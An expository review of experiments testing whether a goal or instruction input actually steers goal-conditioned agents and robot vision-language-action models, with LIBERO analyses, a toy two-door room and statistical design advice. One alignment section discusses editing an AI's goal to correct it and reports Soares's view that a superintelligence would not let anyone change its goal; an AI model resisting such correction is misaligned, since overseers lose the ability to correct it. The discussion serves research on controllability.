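# Experimental tests of whether a goal input causally controls agent behavior

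## Goal inputs and what it means for one to control behavior

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the agent's current state and a goal. It is usually written π(a|s,g), the probability of action a in state s given goal g. An ordinary policy, π(a|s), has one task, which training builds into its weights. A goal-conditioned policy should serve many tasks with the same weights, so changing g should change its behavior in the same state. The part of the input that carries g is the goal input, also called the "goal channel" or "goal slot."

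Writing the policy as π(a|s,g) doesn't guarantee that it depends on g, though. If π(a|s,g) is the same for every g, the policy is goal-blind, even if its architecture includes a goal input. It can still score well wherever the surroundings reveal the task. For example, a robot trained in a room where people only ever asked it to open the cabinet will open the cabinet, but we can't tell from its success rate whether the instruction had any effect. Researchers have developed a range of experiments to test this, most of which change the goal input, hold everything else fixed and record what the agent does.

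*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) points out that the goal influences the agent's actions but not the dynamics of the environment. This makes the goal's effect easier to isolate than most causal effects. If two runs have the same starting state and random draws and differ only in the goal, any difference in how they end must come from the policy's response to the goal.

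### From target states to instructions

The simplest goal is a state of the world that the agent should bring about. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for learning to reach such goals, defines the task as reaching any state from any other in as few steps as possible. The policy should maximize, for every goal g, the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ δ_g(sₜ), where δ_g indicates whether the agent is at the goal and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives earlier arrival more weight. Goals in *OGBench* are complete states, but other work specifies only part of a state, such as the position of a box on a table.

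Goal inputs are older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm for agents whose goals change over time, and reported that it learned faster than standard Q-learning and carried knowledge over from one goal to another. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, used neural networks for the same problem. A value function V(s) estimates how much reward an agent can expect from state s. Their version, V(s,g;θ), also takes a goal g as input, and uses one set of parameters θ for every pair of state and goal. The goal could be a grid of pixels showing the desired state, or a vector with a single 1 whose position identifies the goal.

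Schaul and colleagues also ran early tests on goals left out of training. In a small grid world, they trained on a random half of the possible goals and got useful value estimates for the other half. In a four-room maze, they trained on goals in three rooms, and the policy could still reach goals in the fourth. They had reason to expect this because goals were represented with the same features as states, and the network had already been trained on states from the fourth room.

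Such policies are hard to train when the only reward is for reaching the goal, because an agent that never reaches it has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n bits, a random target pattern and actions that each flip one bit. Beyond about 40 bits, a standard learner will practically never hit the target. Their remedy, hindsight relabeling, stores each attempt a second time with a state it did reach in place of the original goal, so a failed attempt at one pattern becomes a successful attempt at another. With relabeling, a learner that had managed at most 13 bits solved the task for up to 50. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) traces relabeling back to Kaelbling and turns it into plain imitation. The agent can copy its own trajectories because each one correctly demonstrates how to reach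 its own final state.

In hindsight experience replay, the policy receives the same goal at every time step of an episode, so training never penalizes a policy that uses the goal once and ignores it afterward. Relabeling teaches dependence on the goal only where trajectories from the same start end in different places. Otherwise, the relabeled goal for that start is always the same, and a learner can reproduce the actions without it.

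A goal input can be a number instead of a state. *Decision Transformer*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), treats control as sequence prediction and uses the total reward the agent should collect from now to the end as its goal input. The operator sets this number at the start, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. Chen and colleagues compared this policy with the same network trained without the number on Atari games, using a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. The policy with the number scored 267.5 against 138.9 on Breakout and 106.1 against 85.2 on Pong, while the two were about level on Qbert and Seaquest. Each game had only three training runs, and the Breakout scores varied a lot. Even a solid gain would not show whether setting a low target produces a low score, which is what control by that input would mean. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists later variants that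 condition on future states, other statistics of a trajectory or whole demonstrations.

### Instructions in words, and the LIBERO benchmark

In robotics, the goal input is now often a written instruction. A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and the instruction to movements. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as π(a|v,ℓ), which is again a policy conditioned on a state and a goal, here the image v and the instruction ℓ.

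Many tests of VLAs use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed it to study how robots transfer knowledge as they learn one task after another. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing: Spatial varies where objects are, Object varies which object to move, and Goal varies what to do. The other 100 tasks vary all three, and the ten long tasks among them form the suite now known as Long.

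A test of the goal input depends on how much of the task can be inferred from the picture alone. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) determined this from the benchmark's task files. In Goal, all ten tasks share one scene with the same objects in the same places, so only the sentence can distinguish "turn on the stove" from "put the bowl on the plate". In Object, each of the ten tasks has its own scene. In Long, eight of the nine scenes are used for only one task each.

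Spatial is the easiest suite to misread, because its instructions look necessary. Every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the instruction specifies which of two identical bowls to move. But the starting arrangement differs from task to task, and each arrangement always goes with the same bowl, so the arrangement alone identifies the correct one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) therefore calls the instruction redundant by construction in this suite.

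Lian and colleagues measured this by training a VLA on all four suites with the instruction masked, so that it received only the images, and comparing it with the same model trained normally.

| Suite | Scenes | Tasks | What separates the tasks | Success with instruction | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 10 | starting arrangement, and with it which bowl to take | 97.8% | 90.2% |
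| Object | 10 | 10 | which object goes in the basket; each task has its own scene | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 9 | 10 | mostly the scene | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 1 | 10 | the goal alone | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The first four columns follow the parse by Trinh and colleagues, and the last two follow the experiment by Lian and colleagues. On Goal, the masked model completed about one task in ten, as expected from a policy that cannot tell ten tasks apart. On Object, it did slightly better than the unmasked model.

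Why a scene that identifies its task makes the instruction redundant follows from Bayes' rule, which Lian and colleagues write as

π(a|v,ℓ) = p(ℓ|a,v) · p(a|v) / p(ℓ|v).

Here p(a|v) is the probability that a policy takes action a given only the picture v. If the picture determines the instruction, then p(ℓ|v) is 1 for the instruction that goes with the scene, and p(ℓ|a,v) is also 1, because the action adds no information about the instruction. The two terms cancel, leaving π(a|v,ℓ) = p(a|v). The best imitator then matches the best imitator that ignores the instruction on every scene in the data, so the training objective does not favor a network that reads the instruction.

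This experiment shows that a model can score 99.6% on LIBERO's Object suite without receiving instructions. It doesn't show that models trained with instructions ignore them. Such a model might use them on every task, even those it could complete without them. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this question in real VLAs and concluded that they tend to ignore instructions.

Average scores can also hide whether a policy uses its instruction. The masked model, which receives no instruction, averages 71% across the four suites. Fei and colleagues list 76.5% on the unmodified benchmark for OpenVLA, an early open model. That is only about five points higher, though the comparison is inexact because the two networks differ. Stronger models reach 97%, which a policy without the instruction could not match because it would score too low on the Goal suite. These models must therefore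 use the instruction on Goal, but their averages don't show whether they use it on the other three suites.

An agent can also use the sentence without understanding it. Liu and colleagues found that their policies did no better with language embeddings of the task descriptions than with embeddings of task numbers. With ten fixed tasks, each sentence can serve simply as a label that distinguishes one task from the others.

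### Four claims hiding in one phrase

"The agent follows its goal" can mean four different things, and an experiment that supports one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

1. The goal affects actions. In at least some state, two goals g and g′ give different action probabilities: π(a|s,g) ≠ π(a|s,g′).
2. It affects them in the commanded direction. From the same start, commanding g makes outcome g more likely than commanding g′ does.
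3. It goes on doing so through the episode. At step eight, say, the agent's next action still depends on what the goal input holds at step eight.
4. It does so for untrained goals, ones that never served as commands in training.

The second claim implies the first, but the first does not imply the second, because an input can change behavior without steering it. Scrambling an instruction might make a robot arm freeze, which would show that the text has an effect but would be little evidence that the arm follows instructions. The third and fourth claims each extend the second, and neither implies the other. An agent may respond correctly to every change of command within a familiar set but fail on commands outside it. Another may follow a command it has never seen before, then continue with it after the command has changed.

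Which of these an agent needs depends on its job. A sorting machine with two bins doesn't need the fourth, but a robot that someone may have to redirect mid-movement does need the third.

### The two-door room

The two-door room is a toy environment that illustrates the differences. It is a corridor ten steps long that ends in a red door on the left and a blue door on the right. At each step the agent moves forward along either the left or the right side, and it can switch sides at any step. The tenth step takes it through the door on its side. The goal input is either red or blue, chosen at random with equal probability. The agent can see both the goal input and a lamp on the wall throughout the episode. In 95% of training episodes the lamp is the same color as the goal, and in the other 5% it is the opposite color.

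Five example policies for this room differ in how they respond to the goal input. The *reader* goes to the door that the goal input names, whatever the lamp shows, and would do the same for a color it had never encountered. The *lamp-follower* ignores the goal and goes to the door that matches the lamp. The *inverter* reads the goal at every step and goes to the other door. The *first-step reader* uses the goal at step one to choose a side, then stays on that side without reading the goal again. It needs no memory because its position shows which side it chose. The *lookup policy* acts like the reader at every step when the goal is red or blue, but treats any other goal as red.

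Ordinary success is the share of fresh episodes, drawn exactly as in training, in which the agent goes through the commanded door.

| Policy | Ordinary success | Goal affects actions | In the commanded direction | Through the episode | For untrained goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 100% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lamp-follower | 95% | no | no | no | no |
| Inverter | 0% | yes | no | no | no |
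| First-step reader | 100% | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Lookup policy | 100% | yes | yes | yes | no |

The lamp-follower succeeds whenever the lamp and goal agree, which is 95% of the time. This is also the goal-blind ceiling, the highest success rate any policy could reach here without seeing the goal. The inverter always picks the wrong one of the two doors, so it scores zero. The other three policies always succeed.

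The goal input controls the inverter's behavior as tightly as it controls the reader's, and anyone who discovered the reversal could steer the inverter perfectly by commanding the other color. The goal input can't be used to steer the lamp-follower at all. Ranking the agents by success gives nearly the opposite order, because the lamp-follower scores only slightly below the reader while the inverter appears broken.

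The three agents with perfect scores are harder to tell apart. The reader, the first-step reader and the lookup policy take the same action at every step of ordinary episodes, so no number of those episodes could distinguish them, however closely the trajectories are examined. Distinguishing them requires unusual episodes. If the goal changes from red to blue at step five, the first-step reader still walks to the red door. If a green door is added and the commanded goal is green, the lookup policy goes to the red door.

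We should expect training to produce the lamp-follower, because following the lamp already earns 95% of the available reward and leaves only 5% of episodes from which to learn that the goal matters. LIBERO-Object is a harsher case because it is like a room where the lamp is always right, which leaves no such episodes.

### Why alignment researchers care about an editable goal

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If a system kept its goal in one identifiable place, people could correct the system by editing that goal, provided the system acted on the edit. Editing the lamp-follower's goal input has no effect on its behavior, and neither does editing the first-step reader's goal input after step one.

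The alignment researcher John Wentworth based a strategy on this picture in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*. The strategy assumes very good interpretability tools, which read a network's internal workings. Researchers would use these tools to find the AI's internal concept for the desired target, such as what the user intends, and the internal search process that works out how to achieve things. They would then set the search's input to that concept. The strategy also assumes that the AI's concepts resemble human ones closely enough to be recognizable, and that the AI contains a search process general enough to accept a new target.

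Wentworth argues that if both hold, the inner alignment problem disappears, because engineers would write the goal in directly. The inner alignment problem is that a trained system may end up with a goal other than the one its training was meant to instill. Engineers would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth does not think the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

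Most of the disagreement in the comments concerns the search process. One commenter doubts that the systems that matter will have one. A model might generate ten plans and pick the best, in which case the result depends mostly on which ten it generates, and changing the criterion for the final pick changes little. Another brings up the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with highly specialized knowledge of what wins games. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its endgame tables would be useless and its shortcuts misleading. Replying to a related worry, Wentworth says that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide in a maze wherever the exit is. He adds that people often take on quite arbitrary assignments at work and figure out how to do them.

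Nobody in the exchange has data, and the answer may well differ from system to system. But the Stockfish example shows one way an edit can fail. The slot can hold a new value while the skill that uses it remains fitted to the old ones, much as the lookup policy receives "green" as input and goes to the red door.

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, warns against assuming that an AI will have a clean goal slot at all. He expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of interconnected makeshift parts, with no separate goal that the rest serves. He considers building anything like a goal slot that stays stable while the system reflects on itself a major achievement in its own right. He thinks a superintelligence might eventually reorganize itself around a definite goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal. He was correcting readers who thought he expected any practical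 AI to be organized around a single objective, with the difficulty being to get the right one into the slot. He states his position there without arguing for it, so it should be treated as informed opinion.

Soares also complains about how people typically respond when he asks them, as a thought experiment, to design an AI that would single-mindedly maximize the amount of diamond in the world. They propose training schemes that might make a system care somewhat about diamonds in some contexts, which he thinks misses the point. The same difference, between caring somewhat about a goal in some contexts and pursuing it single-mindedly, separates the first of the four claims from the other three. A VLA or a goal-conditioned robot does have a goal slot, built in by its engineers, so for these agents Soares's doubt takes a milder form. Experiments can test whether the rest of the policy is organized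 around the slot or only reacts to it occasionally.

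## Designing a fair test: random goals, competence checks and enough trials

A test of the goal input estimates how much the agent's behavior differs when the experimenter sets the goal input to g rather than g′, starting from the same state s. Researchers in causal inference write these interventions as do(G=g) and do(G=g′), to distinguish setting the input to a value from finding it already there. "Behavior" can mean actions or outcomes, which need separate measures.

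For actions, one measure is the total variation distance,

½ Σₐ |π(a|s,g) − π(a|s,g′)|,

which is 0 if the goal makes no difference in state s and 1 if the two goals never lead to the same action. For outcomes, the effect is

P(outcome g | s, do(G=g)) − P(outcome g | s, do(G=g′)).

In the two-door room, with red as g and blue as g′, the outcome effect is 1 for the reader, 0 for the lamp-follower and −1 for the inverter. The action distance has no sign, so it can't distinguish the reader from the inverter. The action distance also depends on when the experimenter measures it. For the first-step reader, the outcome effect measured from the start is 1, but the action distance is 0 at every step after the first.

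*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around this comparison by giving a VLA different instructions for the same observation. The paper distinguishes this from tests that reword an instruction without changing the task. Rewording should leave the policy's behavior unchanged, and a policy that ignores the goal meets that requirement perfectly.

### Why recorded episodes mislead

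Suppose the lamp-follower has run for thousands of ordinary episodes. It took the red door in 95% of the episodes with a red goal and in 5% of those with a blue goal. The logs therefore show a gap of 90 percentage points, all of it produced by the lamp, since the agent never uses its goal input.

An analyst can remove the gap by comparing only episodes with the same lamp color. But this works only if the analyst suspects the lamp and the logs include episodes where the lamp color and goal don't match. Robot datasets often have few such episodes. Fang and colleagues point out that people typically record demonstrations for only a few of the tasks that a scene allows.

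Random assignment solves both problems. The experimenter draws a scene, then draws a goal without regard to the scene, so no feature of the scene, even one nobody noticed, can predict the goal. Any difference in behavior between goals, beyond chance, then comes from the goal input. The goal must be random *given the scene*. Training in the two-door room fails this condition because it picks the goal at random but then sets the lamp to match, which creates the correlation.

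### The goal-blind ceiling

Random goals also reduce the score that a policy can get by guessing. Consider a policy that sees the scene s but not the goal, and that always completes whatever it attempts. In scene s it attempts goal h with probability q(h|s), and h is the commanded goal with probability p(h|s). Its success rate there is Σₕ q(h|s)·p(h|s). This is a weighted average of the p(h|s), so it can't exceed the largest of them. Averaging over scenes gives

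goal-blind ceiling = Σₛ p(s) · max_g p(g|s),

assuming that no outcome satisfies two goals at once.

With the training lamp, the likelier goal has probability 0.95 under either color, so a policy that ignores the goal input can score at most 95%. If the lamp's color is random, each goal has probability 0.5 whatever the color, and this ceiling drops to 50%. A score above the ceiling by more than chance shows that the goal input affects behavior. A score below the ceiling is inconclusive, because an unskilled policy can score below it even if it uses the goal input.

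From Trinh and colleagues' parse of LIBERO's task files, we can calculate ceilings of 100% for the Spatial and Object suites and 10% for the Goal suite. In the Long suite, eight tasks each have their own scene and two share one, so the ceiling is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, provided the two that share a scene start from arrangements that look alike.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*) repeated Lian and colleagues' masked-instruction experiment with a small policy and again came close to these figures, with 9.2% success on Goal. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks where the scene identifies the task, removing language raised success by about 2.7 points.

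A trained baseline like this can score below the ceiling even if its motor skills are perfect. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe such a policy as learning Σ_g p(a|s,g)·p(g|s), a mixture of the behaviors for each goal. An imitator that samples from this mixture picks goals in proportion to their frequency instead of always picking the likeliest. In the two-door room it would score 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so using its score as the ceiling would understate how well the lamp predicts the goal.

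### Disobedience or incompetence

An agent that fails at a commanded task may have ignored the command, or it may have tried and failed. The failure shows that the agent ignored the command only if it can do the task when nothing competes with that task.

Fang and colleagues checked this by telling three VLAs to handle objects that had only been background in training. Average success was 20.0%. When they removed the object used in the scene's training task and kept the instructions the same, success doubled to 40.0%. On this evidence, competition from the default task explains about 20 points of the 80-point shortfall, and the remaining 60 can't be counted as ignoring the instruction. π0.5 rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, but OpenVLA-OFT, a faster fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%, so it seems mostly unable to do these tasks. The check may understate competence, though,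 because the rest of the scene still looks like the training scene, and an arm might keep reaching for where the missing object used to be.

Experimenters can also choose goals that need the same skill. One real-robot test used cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, so a robot that could lift one could presumably lift the others.

The scoring also has to separate the two kinds of failure, which a plain success rate combines. Each trial should count as *faithful* if the agent did the commanded task, *default* if it did the task that training associated with the scene, and *other* if it did neither. Two of the real-robot scenes show the difference this makes. In each, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives, then gave each alternative command ten times.

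| Scene | Trained task | Faithful | Default | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical cups | lift the middle cup | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| Three drink cans | lift the Coke | 12 | 1 | 7 |

In nearly all the failures with the cups, the agent lifted the wrong cup. With the cans, it reached for the right can but fumbled it in seven of the eight failures. More grasping practice might fix the failures with the cans but would do little for those with the cups.

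The three categories must also be mutually exclusive. In simulation, Fang and colleagues counted whether the gripper touched the commanded object and whether it touched the training object. For the model π0 on their spatial suite, the rates were 70.9% and 37.1%, which add up to 108% because one trial can include both. A rule set in advance, such as scoring only the first object lifted, avoids this overlap. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two observers considered the trial a failure and a third considered it a success. The paper recommends writing detailed success criteria in advance and adding yes/no questions about partial progress. For a goal test, a useful question is "did it reach for the commanded object?"

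An agent can also complete the instructed task by coincidence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes conditions in which OpenVLA-OFT carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, and completed the instructed task only when it was the same as the default. Experimenters should leave such matching trials out of the count, because the agent would behave the same way whether it was following the instruction or repeating its default.

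Finally, the alternative goal must be feasible from the starting state and within the time limit. If the object named in the command is absent, even a policy that follows instructions perfectly will fail. *MESA* (2026), a robot benchmark, tested π0.5 with an instruction drawn at random from the whole benchmark while the scored task stayed the same. Success dropped sharply, which is good evidence that the instruction matters. But the objects in *MESA* vary between episodes, so a random instruction may well be impossible to carry out, and the drop doesn't show whether the arm would have followed a feasible new one.

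### Pairing the runs

Starting conditions can affect results more than the factor being tested. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting positions. The overall success rates were 72% and 80%, but both policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had started from the easy positions more often, the comparison would have been meaningless.

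The remedy is to run every goal from every starting position. In simulation, each pair of runs can share a random seed, which fixes the starting state and the random draws. For hardware, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes a protocol that is easy to adapt to goal tests. The team ran all competing policies from one starting condition, in random order, before moving on to the next condition, and the evaluator didn't know which policy was running. A goal test replaces the policies with goals, and the evaluator can record which object the robot moved without knowing the command.

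Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the variance of an average paired difference over n items as (Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A,B))/n. If the two conditions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance without adding trials.

Seeds don't always stay matched. *ChunkTrust* (2026) compared two ways of executing a robot policy's actions, but exact pairing held in only 62 of 100 combinations of task and setting because some scenes failed to build. The paper rightly reports the exact pairs separately.

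### How many trials

Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands stated how many trials lay behind a success rate. The number determines how much a rate can support. For a success rate p over n independent trials, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1−p)/n).

When the true rate is 50%, the 95% confidence interval for a measured rate is about ±31 points with 10 rollouts, ±14 with 50 and ±4.4 with 500. A goal's effect is the difference between two rates, so its interval is √2 times wider if the trials are not paired, or about ±20 points with 50 rollouts per goal and ±6 with 500. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a policy that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 70% of the time requires about 356 independent trials of each.

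This formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where goal test results often fall. If a robot obeys ten times out of ten, the formula gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that its intervals were too narrow even with 100 trials, and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The table of Wilson intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten trials, and 0% to 28% for none. So an agent that obeys in all ten trials might still disobey about a quarter of the time.

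Lowering the goal-blind ceiling often helps more than adding trials. In ordinary episodes of the two-door room, the lamp-follower has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of completing 50 episodes without an error, which would make it indistinguishable from the reader. With a random lamp, the lamp-follower's chance of a perfect score is only 0.1% after ten episodes.

Robot time is expensive, and *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardware tests often stop at 10 to 60 trials. Checking the results after every trial and stopping once they look significant would produce too many false positives. The paper's method allows early stopping by treating the test as a series of bets. A score X starts at 1, and each pair of runs multiplies it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the progress made in the two conditions and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen before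 the pair. In a goal test, both would measure progress toward outcome g, with r₁ from the run commanded to reach g and r₀ from the run commanded to reach g′. If the command doesn't help, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the experimenter can stop once X reaches 20. If every pair gives r₁ = 1 and r₀ = 0, the maximum stake doubles X each time, and five pairs are enough. The paper reports needing up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

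### Rollouts that repeat one another

These calculations assume independent trials, but rollouts of the same task usually aren't. If a policy has one fixed habit per scene, fifty rollouts of one command in one scene will either all be faithful or all fail, so the last 49 add no information.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, cites the standard correction from survey sampling. With m rollouts per task and a correlation ρ between rollouts of the same task, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(m − 1). LIBERO's usual protocol, as *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) describes it, is 50 fixed starting states for each of ten tasks, or 500 episodes per suite. The correction gives these intervals for 500 rollouts at a 50% success rate:

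| Tasks × rollouts per task | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 50 | ±4.4 | ±10.6 | ±22 |
| 50 × 10 | ±4.4 | ±6.0 | ±10 |
| 500 × 1 | ±4.4 | ±4.4 | ±4.4 |

The values of ρ are illustrative, but ρ is probably high in goal tests because whether a policy follows the goal depends heavily on what it learned to associate with the scene during training. For the same number of rollouts, adding scenes and goals is better than adding repeats.

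Whether to correct for clustering by task depends on the claim. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* pools trials from a fixed set of tasks and calls the resulting error negligible, which is reasonable for a claim about those tasks. If the claim is that a policy follows instructions in general, the tasks are a sample, and ten tasks is a small sample. The correction is also unreliable with so few tasks. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual cluster-adjusted errors, and Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on such errors miss their stated coverage in small samples. With ten tasks, reporting the result for each task is safer than relying on one interval.

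Giving an agent several commands in one continuous run causes the same problem. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory jobs without resets, notes that each job starts from whatever state the previous one left behind, so the analysis must treat the whole run as a single unit or model the dependence between jobs. Six commands given to a robot without a reset therefore provide fewer than six independent tests of obedience.

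## Swapping the goal in an unchanged situation

The most direct test of a goal input is to change it and leave everything else alone. It takes four steps.

1. **Fix the starting situation.** This means the scene, the position of everything in it and the random seed, including any randomness inside the policy. π0.5, for example, generates each short sequence of movements from random noise. As Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), this noise doesn't depend on the instruction, so two runs can share it.
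2. **List the feasible goals.** Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, do this for LIBERO scenes by combining the movable objects, the places the arm can reach and the possible actions. They then check in the simulator that the arm can grasp each object and that the program can detect success.
3. **Run the agent once for each goal from the same start**, including the default task, then repeat from other starts.
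4. **Tabulate commanded against achieved goals**, with a row for each command and a column for each outcome.

The cell in row g and column h estimates P(outcome h | s, do(G=g)). If the goal input has no effect on the policy, all the rows are the same apart from random variation. If the policy produces the outcome each goal specifies, the counts lie on the diagonal.

A full table needs one run per goal from each start. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a smaller design, which pairs each task from LIBERO's Goal suite with the instruction for the next task on the list. This design needs only two runs per start, but it tests only one wrong goal for each task.

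In the two-door room, four runs per policy are enough because the policies behave the same way every time. The last three columns show which door the agent goes through.

| Lamp | Commanded | Reader | Lamp-follower | Inverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | red | red | blue |
| red | blue | blue | red | red |
| blue | red | red | blue | blue |
| blue | blue | blue | blue | red |

In the two middle rows, where the command disagrees with the lamp, the lamp-follower and the inverter go through the same door and both fail. An experimenter who ran only the swapped commands couldn't tell an agent that ignores its goal from one that reverses it. The two agents go through different doors in the first and last rows, which is why step 3 includes the default task.

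Fang and colleagues publish enough detail on their real-robot trials to build such tables. One scene had three identical cans of corn, one on the tabletop, one on a plate and one in a bowl. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the can on the tabletop, one with the can on the plate and one with the can in the bowl. The table shows which can the robot went for, whether or not it lifted the can.

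| Commanded can | Table | Plate | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the table (default) | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| on the plate | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| in the bowl | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The rows clearly differ, so the instruction affects which can the robot takes. When told to take the can in the bowl, the robot never took the default can, but it took the one on the plate half the time. It seems to have recognized that the command wasn't about the table without reliably distinguishing the bowl from the plate. Counting only faithful and default outcomes would have hidden this pattern of errors.

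When one goal is part of another, the list of outcomes must distinguish completing only the smaller goal from completing both. In a different scene, Fang and colleagues trained the robot to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they told it to put only the apple on the tray, it added the banana in eight of ten trials. Checking only whether the apple was on the tray would have counted all ten trials as following the instruction.

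### Comparing actions and comparing episodes

An experimenter can also swap the goal without moving the robot, by giving the policy the same image with two different instructions and comparing the actions it produces. This test is quick and doesn't depend on whether the arm has the skill to finish the task. But changing the instruction may change a single action without changing the outcome.

Another policy for the two-door room stays on the side named by the goal for three steps, then follows the lamp. Swapping the goal at step one changes its action completely, so the action distance is 1, the maximum. The outcome effect is 0 because the lamp always determines the door. In contrast, the first-step reader has no action effect after step one but a full outcome effect.

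Small differences can also persist through an entire episode without changing how it ends. Suppose, as an invented example, that a gripper moves along a line between two objects 200 mm apart. At each step the policy covers 20% of the remaining distance to the default object, and the instruction adds 5 mm toward the commanded one. The gripper settles 25 mm from the default object, where the two movements cancel (0.2 × 25 = 5), and then closes on the default object. An action comparison could detect the instruction's effect at every step even though the robot never carries the instruction out.

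*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar combination in two VLA architectures. The policies were sensitive to language and tracked objects visually, but chose the wrong action for the task.

Comparing actions is therefore enough to show that the goal affects behavior, the first of the four claims listed earlier, but showing that it changes behavior in the commanded direction requires whole episodes. Experimenters also shouldn't compare two complete runs action by action, because after the first difference the agent is in different states, and its later actions would differ even if it never read the goal again.

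### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues built the LIBERO-CF ("counterfactual") benchmark to apply this test to VLAs. It keeps LIBERO's layouts but gives the robot other feasible instructions, for which the training data had few or no demonstrations in that scene. It has 50 tasks in four suites, with 50 trials per task. The Spatial suite targets objects that were only background in training, the Object suite names a different object to move, the Long suite adds new targets to tasks with several steps, and the OOD ("out of distribution") suite uses unseen objects.

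The benchmark's *grounding rate* is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the target object, and its *success rate* is the share in which the robot completes the task. Fang and colleagues calculate both rates for the commanded task and for the default task. They tested X-VLA, a smaller model, as an additional check. The table gives success rates in percent, with the commanded task first and the default task second.

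| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1.1 / 80.7 | 24.4 / 56.9 | 3.2 / 58.9 |
| Object | 0.0 / 97.6 | 5.8 / 66.8 | 0.0 / 50.2 |
| Long | 0.2 / 54.4 | 15.8 / 50.4 | 47.6 / 9.1 |
| OOD | 0.1 / 81.7 | 6.9 / 69.6 | 4.4 / 38.8 |
| Average | 0.4 / 78.6 | 13.2 / 60.9 | 13.8 / 39.3 |

On average, π0.5 completed the default task more than four times as often as the commanded task. OpenVLA-OFT almost never completed the commanded task. The grounding rates are higher but show the same pattern. π0.5 touched the commanded object in 30.8% of trials and the default object in 65.6%, while OpenVLA-OFT touched the commanded object in 4.7% and the default object in 83.6%.

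An instruction can have an effect even when the default rate is high, so the default rate should be compared with how often the model completes the same task when told to. On LIBERO's ordinary Object suite, Fang and colleagues measured that completion rate at 98.4% for OpenVLA-OFT and 98.2% for π0.5. With a different command, OpenVLA-OFT still did the default task 97.6% of the time, so in these scenes it behaves like the lamp-follower. π0.5 did the default task only 66.8% of the time. The new command therefore prevented the default task in almost a third of π0.5's trials, but the robot completed the commanded task in only 5.8%.

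X-VLA's average of 13.8% is almost identical to π0.5's, but it can mislead because how well X-VLA follows instructions depends on the suite. Nearly all of the average comes from the Long suite, where X-VLA did the commanded task five times as often as the default one. In the Object suite, it never completed a commanded task.

Zhang and colleagues reran π0.5 on three of the four suites and got success rates within half a percentage point of the original results. Their rate for reaching the commanded object was lower, at 17.7% compared with about 24% in the original results for the same suites. They counted only the first object the gripper closed on, whereas the original grounding rate includes any contact during the trial.

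### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy that also reveals something about the goal signal. At each step, their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, computes the action a(v,ℓ) that the policy would take with image v and instruction ℓ, and the action a(v) that it would take with the image alone. It then executes

a(v) + ω · [a(v,ℓ) − a(v)].

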